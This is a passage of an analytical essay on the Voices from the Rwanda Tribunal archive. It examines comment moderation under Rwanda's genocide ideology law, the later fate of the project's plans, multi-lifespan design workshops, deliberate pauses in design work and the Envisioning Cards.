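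The organisers thought the clips invaluable for opening a discussion. Friedman and colleagues conceded that they could not isolate the effect of the clips on the participants, and they recorded no participant's opinion of the session. This is a serious gap because recently traumatised people, some of them children, watched lawyers discuss rape and then spoke about their own experiences in front of a group. The session is the team's best example of a Rwandan partner taking the lead, but it also had the greatest potential for harm of any of their examples.

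### Designing a place to comment

The remaining case study concerned a network of legal information centres that the tribunal, the European Union and the Rwandan government funded. A main centre in Kigali supported ten provincial ones, each with a small law collection and a few computers. The team sorted its clips into categories that suited the centre's visitors and installed the website in Kigali, but the comments were much harder to design.

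Suppose a visitor watches a clip and wants to write that the tribunal should also have tried members of the Rwandan Patriotic Front. If the site asks for a name, the visitor will probably write something milder or nothing. One Rwandan colleague warned that people would put "perfume" on their words, and urged the team to let them post anonymously so they could "get rid of the hatred inside them".

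Anonymity protects visitors to the forum, including those who illegally deny that the genocide happened. Because the authorities can't identify who wrote such a post, they are likely to act against the forum. The Rwandan colleagues expected the authorities to shut it down, and perhaps to do more, so they asked for a moderator to read every comment before it appeared. The team's prototype had not provided for this.

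The team took on moderating the comments itself to keep the site independent. The centres depended on the government and the tribunal for money, so critics of either might not have trusted centre staff to moderate. The team also wanted people to be able to write in Kinyarwanda, English or French, but it could not moderate all three languages alone. A colleague suggested appointing two moderators for English and French and two for Kinyarwanda, and sending them the comments in encrypted form. When the team wrote its report, it was still looking for people who could review comments in Kinyarwanda and French.

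This design reconciled free expression, safety and the rule of law about as well as anyone could have hoped, but it left many of the hard decisions to the moderators. Under a law that forbade "stirring up ill feelings", a cautious moderator might well reject the comment about the Rwandan Patriotic Front, even though the forum was meant for honest criticism of the tribunal. Someone typing at a public computer in a small centre is also not very anonymous to the people in the room.

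The team expected to launch the comment system by the end of 2009. The project's website still describes it as "in the process of being developed", and there is no evidence that it ever opened. In *Tribunal Voices Public Launch*, a page about the first showing in Seattle, the project also promised a place for discussion "in the near future".

### Tagging and clipping as safer speech

The team later built two tools that let people take part without writing comments. In its report to the National Science Foundation, posted on Grantome, the team describes them as a response to the 2008 law. *Public curation of a historic collection* (Nilsen, Grey and Friedman, 2012) calls them a means of "speaking safely in public".

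One tool lets visitors select a passage from an interview and give it a title. Staff then set the start and end times before the clip appears on the site. Gallagher Law Library gives the example of a 1-minute-48-second passage from the chief prosecutor, Hassan Jallow, which someone had labelled "the limitations of legal justice". The other tool lets visitors tag a video with a word or phrase in Kinyarwanda, English or French. The tagging form, which appears for instance on Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal's *Charles Kamuru*, has fields for nationality, gender, decade of birth and profession, but not for a name. The team hoped to learn from these details how different groups describe the same material.

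A visitor who wanted to criticise the tribunal could now highlight the passage in which Taku calls it a "victors' court", under a neutral title such as "the prosecutor's independence". This is considerably safer than writing the criticism, because Taku has already said the words under his own name and the visitor only points to them. It is also much more limited, because people can't answer each other, describe what happened to them or disagree with all 49 interviewees. One of the team's Rwandan colleagues had hoped that people would move towards reconciliation by exchanging messages on the site, which tags don't allow.

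Tagging still carries some risk. A tag can be any phrase, so a visitor could enter "double genocide". Visitors' answers to questions about themselves could also identify someone in a small group, such as a Rwandan woman born in the 1950s who works as a judge. The team could reduce the risk of identification by letting only its own members see the answers next to the tags.

### How the law has changed

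Rwanda has revised its genocide ideology law twice since the fieldwork. The government announced a review in April 2010 and passed a new version in 2013. According to Human Rights Watch, this version defined the offence more precisely, required proof of intent and cut the maximum sentence from 25 years to 9, but several articles could still criminalise free speech. A third version, *Law Nº 59/2018 of 22/8/2018 on the Crime of Genocide Ideology*, appears to be the one in force. It sets prison sentences of 5 to 7 years for promoting genocide ideology and for denying, minimising or justifying genocide. It no longer has separate penalties for children and teachers.

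The current law is easier for a moderator to apply. Mockery is now a crime only when it targets someone as a survivor of genocide, and the law lists the forms of denial: stating that the genocide was not genocide, that there was a double genocide, or that nobody planned it, and distorting the facts to mislead the public. A comment that the tribunal should have tried more people does not obviously fall under any of these, though a hostile prosecutor might argue that it distorts the facts.

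In other respects the 2018 law is worse for the design. It treats both a website post and "a message sent to a person" as public acts. Review before publication would still protect the forum, but a writer might commit the crime just by submitting a comment to a moderator, even if the moderator rejects it. To protect writers as well, the team would have to ensure that nobody could trace a submission, or keep to tags and clips.

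The law may also affect the interviews themselves. The defence lawyer Beth Lyons's comments about the lack of evidence for planning come close to a claim that the law now names as denial. A teacher who shows Lyons's interview for discussion is probably safe, because the offence requires intent, but may not want to take the risk.

Enforcement continues. In October 2026 the minister of national unity warned that genocide ideology had not disappeared, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a reprint from the Kigali newspaper The New Times. The newspaper had earlier reported 250 cases during a single commemoration period. Other laws also restrict online speech. Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026) describes how a judge kept two journalists from a YouTube channel in detention that June on a charge of publishing rumours "that may incite fear". They had reported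 on an unofficial detention centre, not on the genocide.

Friedman's team developed policies for re-examining the design after changes like these revisions. There seems to be no published account of a review after either one.

### What came of the plans

Friedman and colleagues reported plans or results for six of the organisations. The later evidence is uneven.

| Organisation | Reported after the 2009 fieldwork | Later evidence |
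|---|---|---|
| Information centres | Clips on a website in Kigali; comments due by the end of 2009 | The project's website reports clips in centres across Rwanda; no evidence that comments opened |
| Never Again Rwanda | School curriculum; two student films | Curriculum and an 11-minute film, *Justice in Rwanda*, on the project's website; no evidence of teaching in schools |
| Kigali memorial | Clips in the main exhibit by February 2010; a public film night | No evidence found for either |
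| Hope After Rape | Session in Goma; a DVD on sexual violence | The project's website confirms the session; no evidence of the DVD |
| National University of Rwanda | Clips on the internal network; talks about an archive | No evidence of continued use or of an archive |
| National Unity and Reconciliation Commission | Clips in retreats that reach about 60,000 people a year | No evidence found |

The figure of 60,000 is the yearly attendance at the commission's retreats, not the number of people who saw the interviews. The plan to use interview clips at the retreats was less firm than it looks, because Friedman and colleagues wrote in one place that the retreats "will" use them and in another that the commission "would like to".

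The exhibit had the clearest deadline. Durrant, Kirk and Reeves spent a week at the memorial in March 2011, a year after the clips were due to appear. Their paper, *Human Values in Curating a Human Rights Media Archive* (2014), mentions the Voices project as related research and contrasts the project's "external judicial perspectives" with the survivor testimony that the memorial collects. Its short description of the exhibition does not mention the clips, but the researchers were studying the archive, so the omission is only weak evidence that the plan failed.

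The curriculum uses six clips, including one called "Rwandan Frustration with the Tribunal", and teachers can use the lessons separately. None of the clips comes from a defence lawyer, so students don't hear Taku's charge that the court protected the winning side. The omission probably made the lessons safer for Rwandan teachers but somewhat weakened the critical thinking that the curriculum was meant to encourage.

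### Testing the team's verdict

The team chose five signs of near-term success and concluded that all five "point toward success". Diverse organisations, from national commissions to youth clubs, had engaged with the interviews. They had found diverse uses for them, and virtually all intended to continue. The material had reached speakers of four languages, from Kigali to eastern Congo. Rwandans had also acted on their own initiative, notably at Hope After Rape and the memorial. The team acknowledged that it lacked the time and money to reach poorer and more isolated people in the countryside.

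The team chose these measures and applied them to its own work within months of leaving. It also counted plans as results, citing the planned museum exhibit as an example of both diverse uses and Rwandan initiative. The completed uses were the film workshop, the Goma session, the website in Kigali and the clips on the university's network. These are respectable results for a month's work, and the Goma session shows real initiative, but they amount to much less than the verdict suggests. The measure of continuing use was a forecast. None of the five measures would have registered harm or required the team to count viewers.

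Some independent evidence supports the idea behind the project. *In Dialogue* (Merritt, Durrant and colleagues, 2012) quotes a Rwandan history lecturer whose students did not want to speak when he brought up Hutu and Tutsi. He found that video testimony from other countries made them more willing to talk. He was one teacher, and he was not talking about the tribunal interviews, but he described the effect that Friedman's team hoped for.

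Some of the relationships lasted. Friedman and colleagues list Never Again Rwanda, Hope After Rape and the memorial as partners, and the directors of Never Again Rwanda and the memorial sit on the project's advisory board. But judging by their titles, the nine publications on the same page seem to be about design methods and early fieldwork, not how many Rwandans use the collection or what they do with it. The team may already have some of this information, since the tagging form asks for nationality and decade of birth. A count of tags from Rwandans, and of those from Rwandans born in 2000 or later, would be better evidence of use than any of the five signs.

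## Methods for designing across generations

In 2009 Friedman's team asked Rwandans whether they could use the interviews. The team then had to find out what the archive should become over the following decades, which was harder to ask about. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) observe that most people can easily picture next month but many cannot picture 20, 50 or 100 years ahead. The team therefore developed workshop methods to help people think further ahead, working first in Rwanda and then with Rwandans living in the United States.

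### Workshops in Rwanda

The team devised two kinds of workshop to learn how people of different generations saw the interviews and the information system. In a meaning-making workshop, participants discuss what an interview clip means and whether it matters to them. In an envisioning workshop, they imagine an ideal information system and the barriers that might keep people from reaching or reusing the collection in the long term. Keeping the two apart makes sense because someone may think Taku's charge of victors' justice is important and still not want a website where anyone can comment on it.

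Yoo, Lake and colleagues presented the Rwandan work at CHI in *Envisioning across generations* (2013). Their local partner was Healing and Rebuilding Our Communities, a Quaker-based organisation whose workshops bring survivors and perpetrators together. Its coordinator, Theoneste Bizimana, was one of the paper's eleven authors. The Rwandan members of the team were counsellors and interpreters with experience of trauma, whereas the 2009 team was mostly designers, lawyers and cinematographers.

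In a passage that Friedman and Hendry quote, the researchers say they kept the study separate from their partner's regular healing workshops, but relied on the partner's setting for the place, the mix of participants and their receptiveness. This was probably the only responsible way to bring survivors and perpetrators into one study. But the participants were therefore probably more willing than most Rwandans to talk to people from the other side, so their wishes for the archive may not be typical.

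### A timeline longer than a life

Yoo, Derthick and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-lifespan Design Thinking*, introduced two further methods, which they tried with people from Rwanda and elsewhere in the African Great Lakes region who were living in the United States. The first, the multi-lifespan timeline, is a warm-up exercise. It uses a sheet of paper 160 inches wide and 36 inches high that runs from 100 years in the past to 100 years in the future. Everyday Ethics' *Multi-Lifespan Timeline*, a guide for technology practitioners, specifies marks every 25 years, with one row for social events and another for technology. The organisers fill in 10 to 15 past events beforehand, such as the end of apartheid or the first moon landing. Friedman and Hendry then give participants three tasks:

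1. Stick a piece of tape on the sheet to show your own expected lifespan, taken as roughly 75 years.
2. Add other events from the past 100 years on sticky notes.
3. Imagine events in the next 100 years and add those too.

Participants can put a note between the rows if an event seems both social and technological.

If the scale fills the sheet, each year takes up 0.8 inches and a life of 75 years takes up 60 inches. At a workshop in 2015, someone born in 1985 would run the tape from 24 inches left of the centre to 36 inches right of it, ending in 2060. The remaining 44 inches would cover the years to 2115. The tape is probably the most valuable part of the exercise, because it shows people how much of the coming century they are likely to miss.

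Everyday Ethics omits the tape and has the organisers fill in the past. Participants brainstorm only about the future, then evaluate their ideas as a basis for innovation. A company that followed these steps would be running a trend-forecasting session, with little to remind anyone that other people will have to live with the product.

### From a timeline entry to a design idea

The second method is multi-lifespan co-design. In co-design, the people affected by a system create ideas and prototypes alongside the designers. Groups of three or four start from their timeline. According to Everyday Ethics' *Multi-Lifespan Co-Design*, the groups write stories and make sketches, imagine a group of users and a purpose, build prototypes and present them to the other groups. The organisers set a date, such as 20 years from now, and ask participants to imagine themselves at that date or their children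 at the participants' current age.

Suppose a group in 2015 has written "2035: survivors' children have children of their own" in the social row. One member is a 30-year-old survivor whose five-year-old daughter will be 25 in 2035. The group writes a story in which the daughter watches Adeogun-Phillips describe the witness who had never told her husband about the rape, and wonders what her own mother has kept from her.

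The story suggests a feature that would let a survivor record a private message to accompany a clip and have the archive seal it until a date the survivor chose. When the group sketches this feature, it finds problems that it could ignore in a five-year plan. The mother might die before the date or change her mind, another institution might take over the archive, or a future government might demand the recording. The group therefore has to decide who can open the message, who can destroy it and what happens if the archive changes hands.

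Friedman and Hendry reproduce two of the participants' designs. One is a sketch of Ndi Umunyarwanda, a Rwandan programme of unity and reconciliation, unfolding gradually through 2015, 2020 and 2035. The other is a story about a rape survivor who takes steps towards healing over 20 years.

The book presents both the sketch that extends to 2035 and the survivor's story as evidence of multi-lifespan thinking. But the organisers had asked for a system to be used in 20 years' time, so the sketch may show only that the participants followed instructions. It also has an existing programme continuing for two decades, although political change was one of the main things the team wanted designers to plan for. The survivor's story is more persuasive, because someone at the start of her recovery may need different things from an archive than she will 20 years later.

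### What the workshops can establish

Friedman and Hendry describe the two methods but report no comparison with ordinary workshops. They argue that long-term design needs its own evaluation criteria, reviewing standards, publication outlets and funding. Separate criteria are fair for an archive whose effects may take generations to appear, but the timeline is supposed to change how people think within a single session. Researchers could test that in a day by asking several groups to design something for use in 20 years and giving only half of them the timeline first. Judges who did not know which groups had used it could then count the ideas that depended on births, deaths or changes of government. The 20-year date in the instructions may prompt most of these ideas even without the timeline.

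Participants living in the United States could probably speak more freely about the genocide than people in Rwanda. But they were used to American schools, courts and internet connections, and they would not have to live with the consequences of the system in the same way.

A more basic difficulty is who speaks for later generations. The timeline extends 100 years, but the co-design exercise usually looks only 20 or 35 years ahead, about the length of a generation. Most adults at a workshop in 2015 could expect to be alive in 2035, so they were speaking for their older selves and their children. This is a sensible compromise, since parents know something about their children but almost nothing about the people of 2115. However, someone would have to repeat the exercise in every generation to cover the full duration of a multi-lifespan problem.

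Friedman and Hendry treat the representation of stakeholders as an enduring question. They acknowledge that their approach has no principled framework for deciding whom to include or how to weigh competing interests. They recommend using advocates for members of an affected group who cannot represent themselves. Advocates help with living people, whom they can get to know and sometimes consult, but they have to guess the interests of people who will be born in 2080.

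However, designers may not have to guess everything. For *Co-constructing Family Memory*, Jones and Ackerman interviewed 21 people in the United States about how families pass on their stories. Ten were "tellers", nearly all of them older adults researching their family history, and eleven were younger "listeners". The listeners looked for stories themselves, worked out what the stories meant and reconstructed them to suit their own needs. A man in his mid-twenties said that not knowing about his parents' lives seemed "kinda lazy".

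If the descendants of Rwandan survivors behave in the same way, designers do not need to predict what each generation will want to know. It is more important to preserve enough context for later viewers to understand an interview when they can no longer ask the speaker. The study was small and looked at ordinary family history, so it is only weak evidence about families that genocide has divided or silenced.

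### Principles for a system that will change

In a 2016 article in the journal Interacting with Computers, Friedman and colleagues drew on the Rwandan project for what they called "evolving situated design principles". The principles are "situated" because they belong to a particular setting, here transitional justice, and "evolving" because the team expected to revise them. Friedman and Hendry's book cites the article and offers more general guidance, some of which applies well to the archive.

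They advise designers to develop a technology and the rules around it together. Their main example is a software company that planned a shared knowledge base alongside policies for rewarding staff who contributed to it. After the system worked well in one unit, managers released it more widely in an organisation of over 30,000 engineers. For the tribunal archive, the same advice would mean changing the comment software and the moderation policy together whenever Rwanda revised its speech laws.

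They also recommend separating the parts of a system that change quickly from those that should stay stable. Controls built into the lower layers would let later designers turn features off, keep extra copies of data, or destroy data.

A third piece of advice is to look for actions that people can support for different reasons. A survivor might want the archive to keep Beth Lyons's interview as a record of what the defence argued, and a defence lawyer might want it kept because they agree with her. Both can support preserving it without settling their dispute. This approach would help less in deciding whether to show the interview in schools, because the reasons for showing it affect how a teacher introduces it.

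### Pausing on purpose

Sometimes designers cannot find an acceptable way to handle a value tension. Friedman and Hendry suggest that they then consider stopping work for a while. Better ideas may occur to them, or a change in technology or politics may make a solution possible. Friedman and Yoo had developed this idea from the Rwandan project in *Pause*, where they identified five "rhythms" of pause. Their names can be read roughly as follows:

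- **Periodic hiatus:** the designers take breaks at intervals.
- **Pending future event:** they wait for something they expect to happen, as with the interview that one person wanted sealed until the tribunal closed.
- **Responding to the socio-political climate:** they wait because the law or public feeling makes the work unwise.
- **Temporary closure:** they shut the work down for a time.
- **Laying fallow:** they leave the work alone, as a farmer rests a field, and may not know when they will return.

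Pausing can be the responsible choice. Users of a badly designed comment forum could have been imprisoned under Rwanda's genocide ideology law, while a delay would only have kept them from commenting. The team can postpone a forum until 2030 if it can't build one safely now, but postponing interviews is riskier because the judges may die first.

From the outside, a pause can look just like abandonment. A visitor to the site cannot tell whether the team stopped work on the unfinished comment forum because of the law and intends to return, or abandoned it because money or interest ran out.

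Friedman and Yoo answer partly with practical advice. *Pause* includes heuristics for managing a pause and for restarting the design process afterwards, whereas abandonment involves no such plan. But an intention to return is easy to lose when a project outlasts its staff. A better safeguard would be a public note stating why the work stopped, what would allow it to resume, who is responsible and when that person will next review the decision. The sealed interview nearly met this standard, because everyone knew which event would end the wait. Work lying fallow needs such a note most, because no particular event will prompt anyone to return to it.

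It is also unclear whether the project is still active. The *Projects* page of VSD Lab, Friedman's research group at the University of Washington, lists Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal among the lab's current projects and "strategic pause" among the project's contributions. But the project's own list of publications ends with the 2017 paper on pause.

None of the five rhythms is a permanent ending, although some systems should end. *The Limits of Time* includes work by Michel and Frenkiel on "zombie technology", which survives for a very long time in a degraded form and burdens later generations. An unmaintained archive could become zombie technology, with broken search tools and unprotected personal details. Its stewards would then need to know how to move the recordings elsewhere and shut down the rest.

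### The Envisioning Cards

The workshop methods take time and a skilled organiser. Friedman's group has also put its ideas into a pack of cards for designers and students, which needs less of both. The original 2011 pack had 32 cards in four suits: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Each card has a title and a picture on one side, and a theme and a short design activity on the other. In 2018 the group added a set of 13 cards with a multi-lifespan suit. Yoo, Logler, Ballard and Friedman followed it with a 2022 conference paper subtitled "Journeying from design theory to tools for action".

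Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024) combined the two sets into a 42-card second edition of *Envisioning Cards*. It has three fewer cards than the original sets combined, probably because a single "Create your Own" card now serves all five suits. They kept the pictures, slightly changed the text of some cards and broadened some examples of stakeholders to include humpback whales, oceans and space. The broader examples suit the third class of multi-lifespan problems, those that depend on slow natural processes.

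Once a group has a first design, an organiser can hand out a card and ask the group to reconsider the design. Friedman and Hendry describe an earlier study that used the original cards this way, along with short written scenarios, to design mobile phones that would keep homeless young people safe. One group of homeless young people invented a flying robot that warned its owner when police were coming. Police officers designed a tough, waterproof phone that would connect a young person with health workers and other services. The book does not separate the cards' effect from that of the rest of the workshop, but the difference between these designs suggests why organisers should let different groups design separately. Older and younger Rwandans might disagree just as sharply about what an archive is for.

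Anyone can download the 2024 cards for free, but the licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. A Rwandan charity could translate the cards into Kinyarwanda for its own staff, but would need permission to share the translation. The cards are meant to help people hand work on to others, but they are harder to adapt than the archive of tribunal interviews that inspired part of them, which has a less restrictive licence.

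### Who has taken up the approach

By 2015 the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, listed over 45 citations of Friedman and Nathan's original proposal. Friedman and colleagues took this as a sign that the idea had interested other researchers, and pointed to the variety of subjects. Heaney had written about nuclear waste as an information problem, Garaba about the archives of African liberation struggles, Jacobs and colleagues about environmental data from forests, and Odom and colleagues about how people inherit digital belongings. The range is impressive, but a citation may be only one sentence in an introduction. The list also includes a study by Nathan, who co-wrote the proposal, and work on collapse informatics, which has a different premise.

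Jones and Ackerman made more substantial use of the idea in 2018, treating family storytelling as a case of multi-lifespan design. They used interviews, rather than the timeline or co-design exercises, to extend the list of problems that designers must consider. A message may take decades to arrive, the sender may never learn whether anyone understood it, and the sender and recipient may know nothing about each other.

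The methods have spread mainly through teaching materials. Friedman and Hendry included the timeline and co-design among their 17 methods of value sensitive design, up from 14 in the 2017 survey, but they cite only the diaspora study for each. Everyday Ethics also offers both methods to practitioners, which makes them easier to find but does not show that any practitioners have run sessions with them.

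The publisher's page for *Pause* recorded 105 downloads in the year to February 2025. Papers that cite it include work from 2023 and 2024 on housing justice, digital photographs, Indigenous views of the future and co-design with disabled people. Many of their titles concern time or rhythm, so the paper has evidently found readers with related interests. Researchers can cite it, however, without testing the method by suspending and restarting a project.

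More recent research on long timescales has often started from other ideas. *Let's Talk Futures* describes a proposal to reverse the usual diagram of possible futures, much as the Aymara people of the Andes do, and design towards the past. *The Limits of Time* covers work by Comber and Eriksson, who trace the harms of computing over generations and even geological time and fear that its waste will leave a lasting mark on the planet. Friedman and Nathan asked what information systems could do about damage that outlasts a lifetime, whereas Comber and Eriksson count computing among the causes of such damage. A designer building an archive to last a century has to consider both the damage it could help address and the waste from replacing its servers and storage.
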